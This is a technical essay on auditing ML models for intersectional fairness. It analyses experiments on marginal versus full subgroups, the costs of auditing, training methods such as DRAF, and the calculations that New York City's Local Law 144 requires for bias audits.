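Social scientists use a similar approach, a type of multilevel model known as MAIHDA, which nests people within combinations of identities. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) describes the inclusion of every combination, whatever its size, as one of the approach's main attractions. According to the paper, pooling should help the smallest combinations most.

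### What pooled estimates can certify

On the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues checked their estimates against the full set of 73,988 hospital admissions. Across 20 samples of 5,000, their regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. This is a modest gain. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making it 20% narrower is equivalent to having about 56% more data, or roughly a subgroup of 16 instead of 10.

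*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports a somewhat larger gain in international school assessments. For groups of 30 or fewer students, its intervals were 28% narrower than those from each group's own data, about the gain expected from nearly doubling the sample. But the paper warns that a narrower interval can reflect dependence on the model instead of greater accuracy for a particular group. A more standard pooling method in the same comparison gave intervals of about 5.8 points for every group, regardless of size. Because this precision didn't depend on how much data a group had, it must have come from the model's assumptions.

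For an intersectional audit, the most important assumption is that subgroups with shared attributes have similar rates. If the model treats one combination of attributes unusually badly, pooling moves that subgroup's estimate towards those of similar subgroups, making the treatment look less bad than it is. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased by design and that this bias reduces the overall error. In their test of five speech recognition systems, the regression moved the estimates for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates (Black men and white women) towards the middle.

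That test also shows how easily an auditor can overstate the amount of data. The dataset has 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, the effects of race and gender remained but the evidence of an interaction disappeared, so they concluded that they couldn't tell from the data whether an interaction exists. They were just as cautious about false negatives in the diabetes data, where they took the wide intervals as a sign that the samples were too small, not as proof of equal performance.

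Pooled estimates and confidence intervals are also used to answer different questions. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models of fairness may be more accurate than raw rates, but argue that these models don't support the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a Bayesian test when any of the four counts (selected and rejected, inside and outside the group) is below 30. This test also needs a prior. The paper uses a flat prior by default and concedes that even this is a modelling choice.

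Ordinary intervals can also miss the true value too often when groups are small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two clinical models rank the patients in each subgroup. In its simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time for groups of 10 and about 95% of the time for groups of 100 or more. The paper could calculate a required sample size for 156 subgroups, and only 57 of them had enough patients.

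If a subgroup is too small, no method that relies on outcomes can certify much about it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* simulated a gap of 15 points in one subgroup. Its test detected the gap in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 people, but in only 9% when it had 5. If a model rejects 90% of the population, the test in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* can't detect that a group with fewer than 35 members is at a disadvantage, even if the model rejects all of them.

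*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting such subgroups as unresolved, along with their sizes, raw gaps, intervals and the smallest gap the test could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data, pool the subgroup with others or adopt a rule that doesn't depend on statistical significance. If the auditor has reason to suspect harm in a subgroup that is still too small, the paper suggests examining which features the system uses, how a sensitive attribute could influence the outcome, and what the organisation has done in documented cases.

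## Experiments that remove marginal groups from the list

The invented lender and employer in the earlier examples show that an audit of subgroups can miss unfairness to women as a whole, but they don't show whether ordinary training produces models with this problem. Kim and colleagues looked for the effect in trained models by running the same training method on four datasets, once with the first-order marginal groups on the list and once without them.

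### Training without the first-order groups

The method trains a small neural network to be accurate, with a penalty for unfairness that depends on the largest difference between any listed group and everyone outside it. A setting called λ controls the strength of the penalty. Raising λ makes the model fairer but usually less accurate. The researchers averaged the results over five random splits of each dataset and, unlike Kearns and colleagues in 2018, measured fairness on data not used in training.

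The test used three measures of unfairness:

- Subgroup unfairness is the largest size-weighted gap among the full subgroups.
- First-order unfairness is the sum of the size-weighted gaps of an attribute's groups, for whichever attribute has the largest sum. If an attribute splits the data in half, this sum is half the difference between the two halves' rates.
- Score unfairness is the largest size-weighted Wasserstein distance between the scores of a first-order group and the scores of everyone.

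Kim and colleagues report that removing the first-order groups could harm first-order fairness even when the model was fair to subgroups. They describe specific effects on two of the four datasets, Communities and Crime and CivilComments (online comments annotated with identities, which the model classifies as toxic or not). For the Adult census data and for Dutch, a census dataset used to predict people's level of occupation, they give only curves.

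On the Communities and Crime dataset, the two versions look similar when first-order unfairness is plotted against accuracy. But the version without first-order groups has no models with first-order unfairness between about 0.02 and 0.2. Unfairness dropped sharply when λ reached 0.2, and values of λ between 0.2 and 0.3 produced no models in that range. If each attribute splits the communities at the median, the missing range corresponds to differences of 4 to 40 percentage points between the two halves.

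With the shorter list, the method could therefore still reach low first-order unfairness, but not a moderate level, which a developer might want if full fairness reduces accuracy too much. This is a drawback, but a less serious one than a model that looks fair to subgroups and remains very unfair to a marginal group.

Sampling error also makes values at the low end of the range less reliable. Each test set contains about 800 communities. If a model treats two halves of the data identically and gives half of each a positive prediction, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is about 0.018 on the first-order measure, which then takes the largest result over 18 attributes, so a measured value of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from zero.

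On CivilComments, the versions with and without the first-order groups had similar first-order unfairness in their yes-or-no decisions, except at low levels of unfairness. Leaving those groups out did harm mainly in the scores, where the version that included them did much better.

Differences in scores matter if a website later changes its cutoff. Suppose half the comments about women score 0.9 and half score 0.1, while half the comments about men score 0.6 and half score 0.4. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model flags half of each group. If the website raises the cutoff to 0.7, the model still flags half the comments about women but none of those about men, a difference that an audit of decisions at the original cutoff would not detect.

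### What else was missing from the list

The removal test used different size thresholds from the main experiments, and Kim and colleagues don't explain why. This matters because the thresholds determined how many full subgroups remained on the list after the first-order groups were removed.

| Dataset | Full subgroups with members | Threshold in the main experiments | Threshold in the removal test | Full subgroups above the removal threshold |
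|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16 | 1% | 20% | At most 4 |
| Dutch | 4 | 20% | 0.1% | 4 |
| CivilComments | 24 | 1% | 20% | At most 4 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,180 | 0.1% | 5% | At most 5 |

(Five subgroups can't each hold more than 20% of the data, which gives the limits for Adult and CivilComments. On Communities and Crime, only five subgroups hold more than 1%.)

On three of the four datasets, then, most of the full subgroups were missing from both lists, so the test didn't compare a list of all the full subgroups with the same list plus marginal groups. Any harm could come from the missing full subgroups, as in the employer example, and not only from the missing marginal groups.

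It is also unclear which second-order groups remained. They probably all stayed, since the standard list includes them and Kim and colleagues mention removing only the first-order groups. However, they describe a higher threshold as a way to exclude higher-order marginal groups, so the 20% threshold may have removed some second-order groups.

The answer affects how to read the results. If the second-order groups stayed on the list, serious harm to first-order fairness would mean that training left large differences for some of them, or that its improvements didn't carry over to new data. This is because the penalty doesn't weight differences by group size, so if training had brought every second-order group to within 5 points of everyone outside it, the averaging proof shows that women and men would be within 10 points of each other. If the second-order groups were also removed, the model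 for Communities and Crime was trained to be fair to at most five groups, and harm to the 36 first-order groups would be unsurprising.

The Dutch dataset avoids both problems. It has only two sensitive attributes, sex and age, so its second-order groups are its full subgroups, and all four are above the threshold. It is the only dataset where the shorter list certainly contained every full subgroup. Given the averaging proof, we should expect only limited harm here, and Kim and colleagues don't describe any in their text.

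The main thresholds also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint of January 2026, Kim and colleagues used 0.1% for CivilComments, 30% for Dutch and 1% for Communities and Crime, all different from the final version. The thresholds for the removal test are the same in both. Kim and colleagues chose the main thresholds by comparing the trade-off between accuracy and subgroup fairness on validation data, so the changes may reflect a rerun. But the best threshold for Communities and Crime changed by a factor of ten, which suggests that the choice was not very stable.

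### Removing second-order groups and changing the threshold

Kim and colleagues also removed the second-order groups while keeping the first-order ones, and reported the results for the Adult dataset. Removing the second-order groups made second-order fairness slightly worse. Including them didn't harm first-order or subgroup fairness, so the researchers recommend keeping them unless training becomes numerically unstable.

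Given the averaging proof, a small effect is expected if this test used the main threshold of 1%. The list would then include 14 of the 16 full subgroups in Adult, which contain 99% of the people. Each second-order group is a union of four full subgroups, so the list would still constrain nearly everyone in most of these groups. With the 20% threshold from the other removal test, the second-order groups would have much less protection, and a small effect would be more surprising. Kim and colleagues don't state which threshold they used.

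A separate experiment kept the training method fixed and varied the threshold from 0.1% to 30%. High thresholds worsened subgroup fairness, and on the Communities and Crime dataset a threshold of 20% also worsened second-order fairness. Both effects make sense, since a higher threshold removes more of these groups from the list.

The opposite effect also appeared on CivilComments, where the lowest threshold, 0.1%, made first-order fairness slightly worse than a higher one did, although the first-order groups were on the list in both cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case penalty. Suppose women differ from everyone else by 8 points and a subgroup with four members differs by 50. The penalty depends on the 50-point difference, so reducing the women's difference from 8 points to 2 would not lower it, and training would reduce the tiny subgroup's difference first.

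At a threshold of 0.1%, a subgroup in CivilComments needs only four comments to make the list. The researchers also found that by the end of training on this dataset, the penalty depended almost entirely on a single group. Putting women on the list therefore doesn't guarantee that training will improve their treatment if the list also contains noisier groups with larger gaps.

Even the tiny subgroups gain little from being listed. Kim and colleagues sorted the full subgroups into the smallest 30%, the next 30% and the largest 40%. For each subgroup, they compared its gap on test data under an ordinary model with its gap under a model trained for fairness.

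| Subgroup size | Effect of fairness training on the test-data gap |
|---|---|
| Large | Smaller gaps at every threshold |
| Medium | Little change or larger gaps at a threshold of 40%, smaller gaps at lower thresholds |
| Small | Little change or larger gaps at every threshold, with wide variation |

The result for small subgroups fits the theorem about sampling error. A model can learn to equalise the predictions for four people in the training data without treating the next four people in that subgroup any better. The researchers conclude that a moderate threshold is best.

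Encouragingly, large subgroups still improved at a threshold of 40%, even though at most two full subgroups can be on the list at that threshold. Unless the dataset had only a few subgroups, the marginal groups probably accounted for much of this improvement. A 40% threshold always keeps at least one of the two groups for each two-valued attribute, and comparing that group with everyone outside it also covers the other.

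### Training on only one kind of group

The main experiments compared the full method, whose list includes both marginal groups and subgroups, with two simpler methods. The subgroup-only method penalises the largest size-weighted gap among the full subgroups. The marginal-only method adds up q gaps in average score, one for each attribute. Each gap is the difference between one of the attribute's two groups and the whole population.

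| Dataset | Subgroup fairness | First-order fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Adult and Dutch | All three methods similar | All three methods similar |
| CivilComments | Marginal-only worse than the other two | Subgroup-only slightly worse than the full method at low levels of unfairness |
| Communities and Crime | Marginal-only worse than the full method | Both simpler methods worse than the full method |

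(On Adult, the marginal-only method did slightly better than the others on the test data. Kim and colleagues put this down to a difference between the training and test data, because the three methods did almost equally well in training.)

The pattern is plausible. Dutch has only four subgroups and Adult has 16, nearly all of them large, so fairness at one level largely ensures fairness at the other. Communities and Crime has 18 attributes and 1,180 subgroups, with fewer than two communities in the average subgroup, so fairness at one level may not bring fairness at the other. Almost all of these subgroups are also too small to have a size-weighted gap of even one point, so the subgroup-only method has very little to correct in them.

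However, this comparison is weaker evidence about the list than the removal test, because the three methods differ in more than their lists. On Communities and Crime, the marginal-only method did worse than the full method on first-order fairness, which it was meant to improve. Missing groups can't explain that, since closing the gap for one group of a two-valued attribute also closes it for the other. The marginal-only penalty uses average scores and adds up all 18 attributes, whereas the evaluation uses yes-or-no decisions and takes the worst attribute. Some of the method's disadvantage could come from this difference, and the same could be true of the subgroup-only method.

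The subgroup-only method also differs somewhat from the one Kearns and colleagues published. The available software handled only false positives and false negatives, so Kim and colleagues wrote their own version for selection rates and replaced the strict maximum with a smooth approximation. Their version covers only the full subgroups. The 2018 method by Kearns and colleagues covered linear threshold groups, which include the marginal groups, so it might have avoided the problem.

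To see whether sparse subgroups cause the difference, the researchers made an artificial version of Adult by cutting its five smallest subgroups from 192–964 people each to 46–60. The full method then did better than the simpler ones on subgroup and first-order fairness, especially at low levels of unfairness.

Sparsity alone seems unlikely to have caused this. After the cut, the five subgroups together have 276 people, or about 0.6% of the data. None of them can have a size-weighted gap above 0.13 points, and they have too few members to change the rates for most first-order groups by much. The researchers also lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.1% for this test, and the smallest subgroups are close to the new cutoff. This change could have affected the full method's results for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

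Kim and colleagues also plotted subgroup unfairness against first-order unfairness for each method and fitted a straight line. The points for the full method were usually closer to the line, by the largest margin on Communities and Crime. A close fit would let a developer control both kinds of unfairness with one setting. But Kim and colleagues measured closeness by adding up squared errors, and a method that produces a narrow range of models can get a low total even if the two kinds of unfairness are barely related.

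### Adding marginal groups in clustering

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment in the other direction, starting with a clustering method that had only the full subgroups on its list and then adding the first- and second-order marginal groups. In the results on Communities and Crime, again averaged over five random splits, the longer list substantially improved first- and second-order fairness and slightly worsened subgroup fairness.

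This is a clearer test than the one in the prediction paper because the shorter list contains every full subgroup, with no size threshold, and is missing only the marginal groups. The method also weights gaps by size, and with 18 attributes the limit on first-order gaps is too loose to rule anything out. If leaving out marginal groups ever does harm, the harm should appear in this test.

The subgroup gap is small to begin with, which helps explain the result. Ordinary clustering of these data into ten clusters, with no fairness penalty, has a subgroup gap of only 0.025, while completely separating two halves of the population into two clusters gives a marginal gap of 0.5 on the same scale. A penalty based on the subgroups alone has little to reduce, and most of what it can reduce is in a few larger subgroups. Adding a first-order group that covers half the communities gives the method a much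 larger gap to reduce.

The small loss in subgroup fairness is also expected with a worst-case penalty. Once marginal groups have the largest gaps, the penalty applies to them and no longer to the subgroups.

Lee and colleagues report similar improvements in first-order fairness on Adult, Dutch, CivilComments and Bank, a dataset from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns. The claim about Bank is puzzling because they use only one sensitive attribute there, marital status. The first-order groups are therefore the full subgroups, there are no second-order groups, and the two lists are identical. Either the general statement was not meant to cover Bank, or the improvement came from something else, such as the random starting point of the training. In the second case, some of the improvement on the other datasets might have the same source.

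The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks because they share three authors and several datasets, including versions of Communities and Crime with the same 1,180 subgroups. Both papers also present their main results on marginal groups as curves without tables, so readers can see which version did better but can only estimate by how much. A search of preprints since mid-2025 found no removal test by anyone else.

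Both papers also rely most heavily on the Communities and Crime dataset, which is an odd substitute for data about individual people. Each row is a community, so a first-order group might be all the communities with an above-median share of Black residents. If a model predicts high crime more often for those communities, it may well harm their residents, but the data don't show how the model would treat any individual.

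The 18 attributes also overlap heavily. Four are racial shares of the population, and six are per-capita figures for different racial groups. The other eight concern language and immigration, and six of those measure recent immigration in slightly different ways. Many of the 36 first-order groups must therefore contain nearly the same communities. An audit of people would rarely include so many versions of one attribute, and 18 distinct attributes could give quite different results.

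CivilComments has a similar limitation, because its rows are comments. Kim and colleagues thus describe specific harm from removing first-order groups only on the two datasets whose rows are not people. The best evidence about people would come from repeating the test on Adult with the main 1% threshold, a stated rule for the second-order groups, and a table of the resulting gaps. The averaging proof suggests that the harm would be small, because 14 of the 16 subgroups would still be on the list.

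## Putting marginal groups back: methods and costs

An auditor can put the first-order marginal groups back on the list with little extra work. With q two-valued attributes, they add only 2q comparisons. The second-order groups add 4 × q(q − 1)/2 more, because each pair of attributes has four combinations of values. It is harder for a developer to train a model to be fair to all these groups, or for an auditor to search every possible combination of attributes.

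### The cost of a longer audit

| Order | Number of groups | q = 4 | q = 18 | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2q | 8 | 36 | 1/2 |
| Second | 4 × q(q − 1)/2 | 24 | 612 | 1/4 |
| Third | 8 × q(q − 1)(q − 2)/6 | 32 | 6,528 | 1/8 |

A plain audit estimates one rate per group, so its running time is proportional to the number of groups, as Kearns and colleagues note. In the Communities and Crime data, with 18 attributes, each community belongs to 18 first-order groups, 153 second-order groups and one full subgroup. Counting all 1,994 communities in all their groups takes about 343,000 additions, which a laptop can do in less than a second. If the auditor already has the counts for the full subgroups, the other counts are sums of these.

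The loss of statistical precision is also small. A longer list produces more gaps by chance, and an auditor can allow for them with the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the groups. With four attributes, adding the first- and second-order groups to the 16 full subgroups brings the total to 48 and widens each confidence interval by 11%.

Even this overstates how much precision an audit loses by adding the marginal groups, because the groups overlap and their errors are related. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) accounts for the overlap by resampling the audit data to find a margin that holds for all the groups at once.

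*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) shows that the sample needed to check every conjunction grows only linearly with the number of attributes, q. The number of conjunctions grows as 3^q, but the required sample depends on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to q.

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the share of all applicants who are approved members of a particular group, to within 2 percentage points and with 95% confidence. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), the auditor needs a sample of about 4,600 people. Estimating this share for all 387 million conjunctions of 18 attributes at once takes about 29,000. These estimates are precise enough for size-weighted gaps, but the precision of a small group's unweighted rate still depends on how many of its members are in the sample.

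### Why searching every combination is hard

The main obstacle to checking every combination is computing time. The learning problem that Kearns and colleagues proved equivalent to auditing is called *weak agnostic learning*. The learner receives labelled examples and a class of rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, the learner must find a rule that also beats a coin flip, though perhaps by less. ("Agnostic" means that no rule has to be right about everyone.)

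Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, but 70% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The group's size-weighted gap is 4 points. Someone who guesses "approved" for members of the group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time. When the overall rate is 50%, the best guess based on membership of a group beats a coin flip by twice the group's size-weighted gap. The group whose membership best predicts the lender's decisions is therefore the one with the largest size-weighted gap.

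This equivalence makes auditing as hard as learning in the worst case. But it also holds on each dataset, so a heuristic that learns well on some data can also audit well on that data.

Putting the marginal groups back is still not hard. The number of first- and second-order groups grows only as q², and there can't be more non-empty full subgroups than people, so a list of all three kinds is quick to check for any realistic number of attributes. The orders in between are harder to check because they make up more than 99.9% of the conjunctions when q is 18.

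Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, studied whether auditing threshold groups becomes easier when the attributes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The proof by Kearns and colleagues doesn't help here, because it relies on learners that only slightly beat a coin flip. The usual way to strengthen such learners is to reweight the examples, but the reweighted data may no longer be Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues instead fix the size of the group. Among groups of the same size, the size-weighted gap is a linear function of the error rate, so an accurate learner finds the worst-treated group directly.

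This gave them one positive and one negative result:

- If the cutoff is at the average, so that each group is exactly half the population, an algorithm can get within any fixed error ε of the largest gap in polynomial time.
- If the cutoff can be anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding even a small fraction of the largest gap, or reliably detect that an unfair group exists. This assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy equations on which much modern cryptography relies, is hard.

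The positive result is mostly of theoretical interest because one step fits a polynomial whose degree grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 when the error ε is 10 percentage points. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extended the negative result to the groups that are exactly half the population. Both results can hold because the 2024 algorithm works for a fixed error, while the 2026 proof rules out errors that shrink slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows.

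An auditor with a moderate number of attributes can search exactly, if a slow worst case is acceptable. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses a general-purpose solver to find the worst-treated conjunction of any order, which covers the marginal groups without listing them. The same search can be used in training, where it finds the worst-treated group for each classifier the solver produces. If that group's gap is above the tolerance, the method adds a constraint for the group and solves again. Fewer than ten constraints are often enough.

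Hsu and colleagues warn that a solver's failure to find an unfair group does not prove fairness. Commercial solvers are fast partly because they use shortcuts and rounding, which can make them miss a solution. An auditor can guard against such misses with little extra work, at least for the first- and second-order groups, by also computing those groups' rates directly.

### Training against many groups at once

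Kim and colleagues wanted to equalise whole distributions of scores. The obvious method trains a separate *discriminator* for each group, which is a function that tries to tell from a person's score whether they belong to the group. With hundreds of groups, this means training hundreds of discriminators alongside the model. Their method, called DRAF, needs only one:

1. Label each person +1 or −1 for every group on the list, depending on whether they belong to it.
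2. Give each group a weight, and add up each person's weighted labels.
3. Use a discriminator g to predict these totals from the model's scores, as in a regression.
4. Adjust g and the weights to make the fit as good as possible.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its prediction error plus λ times a penalty that rises with the fit, and repeat.

If the model's scores carry no information about group membership, no choice of g and weights gives a good fit, and the penalty is low. If women tend to get lower scores, the method can put most of the weight on women and predict their labels from the scores. The model can then lower the penalty only by making the scores of women and men more alike.

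The measure of fit is a modified version of R², the usual measure of how well a regression fits. When all the weight is on one group W, it simplifies to

fit = (average of g inside W) − (average of g outside W)

Suppose g is 0.2 and 0.4 for two women and 0.6 and 0.8 for two men. The fit for women is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The largest absolute value over all allowed functions g is the integral probability metric between the two groups' scores, the same family of distances to which the averaging proof applies. (Two steps in the published proof are each off by a factor of two, but the errors cancel and the theorem is correct.)

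The weights can single out any one listed group, so the best fit over all weights is at least as large as the largest distance for any of them. A low penalty therefore guarantees a small distance for every listed group, including the marginal groups.

A high penalty is harder to interpret. If the list includes both women and men, their labels are exact opposites, so their weights partly cancel. With a weight of 0.8 on women and 0.6 on men, every woman's total is 0.2 and every man's is −0.2. The formula divides by the variance of these totals, so the measured fit is five times the true difference. As the two weights approach each other, the measure grows without limit. This hardly mattered on CivilComments, where training put nearly all the weight on one group, but an auditor should still compute the gaps directly and use this measure only for training.

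To test the running time, the researchers randomly assigned sensitive attributes to 65,536 records. Increasing the number of full subgroups about a thousandfold, from 2^4 to 2^14, raised the running time by 27%. Most of the increase came in the last step, from 2^12 to 2^14. The running time must eventually rise more steeply, because each person needs a label for every group. But for the few hundred marginal groups in a typical audit, the extra time should be minor.

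Marginal groups also make incomplete records usable. If a woman's race is missing, nobody can assign her to a full subgroup, but she still counts as a woman. DRAF gives her a label of 0 for every group that depends on race and keeps her other labels. When Kim and colleagues deleted 1% of the marital-status entries in the Adult data, this version of DRAF balanced accuracy and fairness better than a subgroup-only method that discarded the incomplete records.

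### The covariance version for clustering

Lee and colleagues use the same +1 and −1 labels to train a clustering algorithm, but measure covariance instead of regression fit. Each cluster gets a sign of +1 if it has too many members of a group and −1 if it has too few. Half the covariance between these signs and the group's labels equals the group's size-weighted gap.

The method also allows weighted mixtures of groups, which make training smoother. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the measure for a mixture is at most the weighted average of the groups' gaps. It therefore can't exceed the largest gap on the list, so the inflation that affects the regression version can't occur.

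Each training step takes time proportional to n(Kd + K + M), where n is the number of people, K the number of clusters, d the number of features and M the number of groups. For Communities and Crime, with 10 clusters, 99 features and 1,180 non-empty subgroups, the part in brackets is 2,180. Adding all 648 first- and second-order groups raises it to 2,828, or about 30% more work per step. In some competing methods, the work depends on the number of groups times the number of clusters, so a longer list adds more work.

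### Three ways to protect marginal groups

An auditor can repair a size-weighted subgroup audit by listing the marginal groups, holding the full subgroups to a much tighter tolerance, or adding up the subgroup gaps instead of taking the largest. The tighter tolerance follows from the limit derived earlier. If every full subgroup's size-weighted gap is at most d, a first-order gap is at most 2^(q−1) × d, where q is the number of binary attributes. To keep first-order gaps below 2 points with eight attributes, an auditor would have to hold each full subgroup's gap to 2/128, or about 0.016 points.

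Small subgroups can make this tolerance impossible to meet. If 256 people each form their own subgroup, a model that approves half of them gives every subgroup a gap of 0.5/256, or about 0.2 percentage points. That is 12 times the tolerance, however fairly the model treats women and men. A yes-or-no model can pass only by giving everyone the same decision.

The third repair uses the earlier result that no marginal group's gap can exceed S/2, where S is the sum of the absolute size-weighted gaps of all the full subgroups. In clustering, this holds for each cluster, and adding up the clusters gives the same limit. For the invented lender, S is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 4 points, so the limit is 2 points, which equals the gap for women. The limit from the largest subgroup gap is slightly looser, at 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 points. S/2 is never the looser limit, because S can't exceed 2^q times the largest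 subgroup gap.

In the 256-person clustering example, S is 1 for every equal division of the people, so the limit is always 1/2. The table compares the original clusters with a division that splits every first-order group evenly. One such division puts people with an even number of 1s among their attributes in one cluster and everyone else in the other.

| What the auditor computes | Clusters separated by the first attribute | Every first-order group split evenly |
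|---|---|---|
| Largest gap among the listed first-order groups | 1/2 | 0 |
| 128 × the largest subgroup gap | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half the sum of the subgroup gaps | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An auditor can tell the fair clustering from the unfair one only by listing the marginal groups. The sum isn't enough because S/2 is the largest size-weighted gap of any union of full subgroups, including unions nobody would think to protect. The union of all subgroups above the overall rate always has this gap.

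*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* shows that dividing a group's size-weighted gap by p(1 − p), where p is the overall approval rate, gives the difference between the group's share of approved people and its share of rejected people. Dividing the half-sum S/2 by the same quantity therefore gives the *total variation distance* between the subgroup mixes of approved and rejected people. For the lender this distance is 0.08, so changing the subgroup of 8% of approved people would make the two mixes the same.

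However, the sample needed to estimate this distance reliably can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. If a perfectly fair model approves half of all applicants and every subgroup has ten people in the sample, chance alone would typically make S/2 about 6 points. With 1,000 people in each subgroup, it would be about 0.6 points.

An auditor who has the raw counts should add the marginal groups to the audit list, which takes little extra work and gives their actual gaps. The two limits are more useful to a reader who has only a published maximum or sum.

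### Which orders to include

First-order groups belong on almost any list, and second-order groups are usually worth adding too. Beyond that, sample size is the main constraint. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, each further order halves the average group size. In a dataset of 2,000 people, a third-order group has about 250 members and a fifth-order group about 60. An auditor can add orders until the groups become too small to measure, and still include any full subgroups that are large enough.

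A longer list has another drawback in training if one penalty covers every group and depends only on the worst gap. The weights largely determine which groups the penalty acts on. With the unweighted penalty of Kim and colleagues, small, noisy subgroups can crowd out the marginal groups, as apparently happened on CivilComments.

The size-weighted penalty of Lee and colleagues has the opposite bias. With two equal clusters and 256 equal subgroups, a subgroup entirely in one cluster has a weighted gap of 1/256. If women are half the population and 51% of them are in one cluster, their weighted gap is 1/100. Minimizing the penalty would therefore reduce the women's small gap first and leave the subgroup completely separated.

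One solution is to give each order its own penalty, though the developer then has more settings to tune. Another is to replace the penalty with constraints, as in the mixed-integer method, so that every group, not only the worst one, has to meet the tolerance. The developer could also set different tolerances for different orders. For future work, Kim and colleagues suggest splitting subgroup unfairness into the separate effects of single attributes and of low-order combinations, and controlling each directly.

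## Which groups audit rules require

New York City requires the audit list for automated hiring tools to include both marginal groups and full subgroups. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations an audit must include.

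### The required calculations

An auditor must compare the sexes, then the racial and ethnic categories, and then the combinations of the two ("intersectional categories" in the rule). The categories come from the EEO-1, a form that US employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The worked examples in the rule use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, so the three lists have 2, 7 and 14 entries. Together they contain every conjunction of the two attributes.

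The law covers only sex and race or ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law.

For each category, the auditor calculates the selection rate and then the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category on the same list

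If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer uses.

The rule doesn't weight anything by group size, so the averaging proof applies. If the auditor includes every combination of sex and race and uses the same people throughout, no sex or race can have a lower impact ratio than the lowest ratio among the combinations.

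The same averaging exposes a mistake in DCWP's first worked example. In the race table, the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants (50%), for an impact ratio of 0.97. But in the intersectional table, it selected 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 172 of 395 in total (43.5%). The race table has only 13 more Hispanic applicants but 32 more selections, so applicants of unknown sex can't explain the difference. With the subgroup counts, the impact ratio is 0.84, and Hispanic applicants drop from second of the seven categories to last, narrowly behind Black applicants. All the other rows add up.

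### Categories below 2%

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then give the auditor's reason for leaving it out, the number of applicants in the category, and its selection or scoring rate. A reader can therefore calculate the missing ratio with one division.

In DCWP's first example, four of the 23 categories each contain less than 2% of the 2,571 applicants. One of the four, Native American or Alaska Native women, has the only impact ratio below 0.8 (0.789). The rule lets the auditor leave this category out, and the published audit would then show no ratio below 0.8. The low ratio is weak evidence, though, because the tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

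Because the threshold is a share of the data, it has the opposite effect in a small audit. The second example has only 168 applicants, and 2% of that is 3.4 people, so the auditor must calculate ratios for categories with as few as four people. One of these, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, ties with Hispanic men for the highest scoring rate (3 of 4 and 12 of 16 above the median). If Hispanic men had done slightly worse, every ratio on the list would have depended on those four people.

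The earlier example of 1,000 job applicants, in which the model selects 38% of women and 62% of men, shows what each requirement adds. The table treats each of the 31 ethnic groups as a category.

| Calculation | Selection rates | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 38% and 62% | 0.61 |
| Ethnicity | 50% in all 31 groups | 1.00 |
| Combinations, without those below 2% | 50% in both remaining subgroups | 1.00 |
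| Combinations, all 62 | 30%, 50% and 70% | 0.43 |

Only the comparison of women with men is certain to produce a low ratio. Each small ethnic group is exactly 2% of the applicants, so the auditor must include it, but its selection rate is 50%. The 60 small subgroups are 1% each, so the auditor may leave them all out. The summary would still have to show that the model selected 3 of 10 women and 7 of 10 men in every small ethnic group, and a reader who looked through those 60 rows would see the pattern.

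The real categories are broader, which would help here. Suppose the large ethnic group is one of the seven, and the other six each combine five of the small groups. Each of the six then has 50 women and 50 men. Each of these subgroups is 5% of the data, so the auditor would have to report the ratio of 0.43.

Even with that ratio, the employer could use the tool. As Gerchick and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum impact ratio and requires employers only to commission the audit and publish a summary.

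### Published audits and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when enforcement began, to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the usual warning level in US employment law. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combined categories, not by sex alone.

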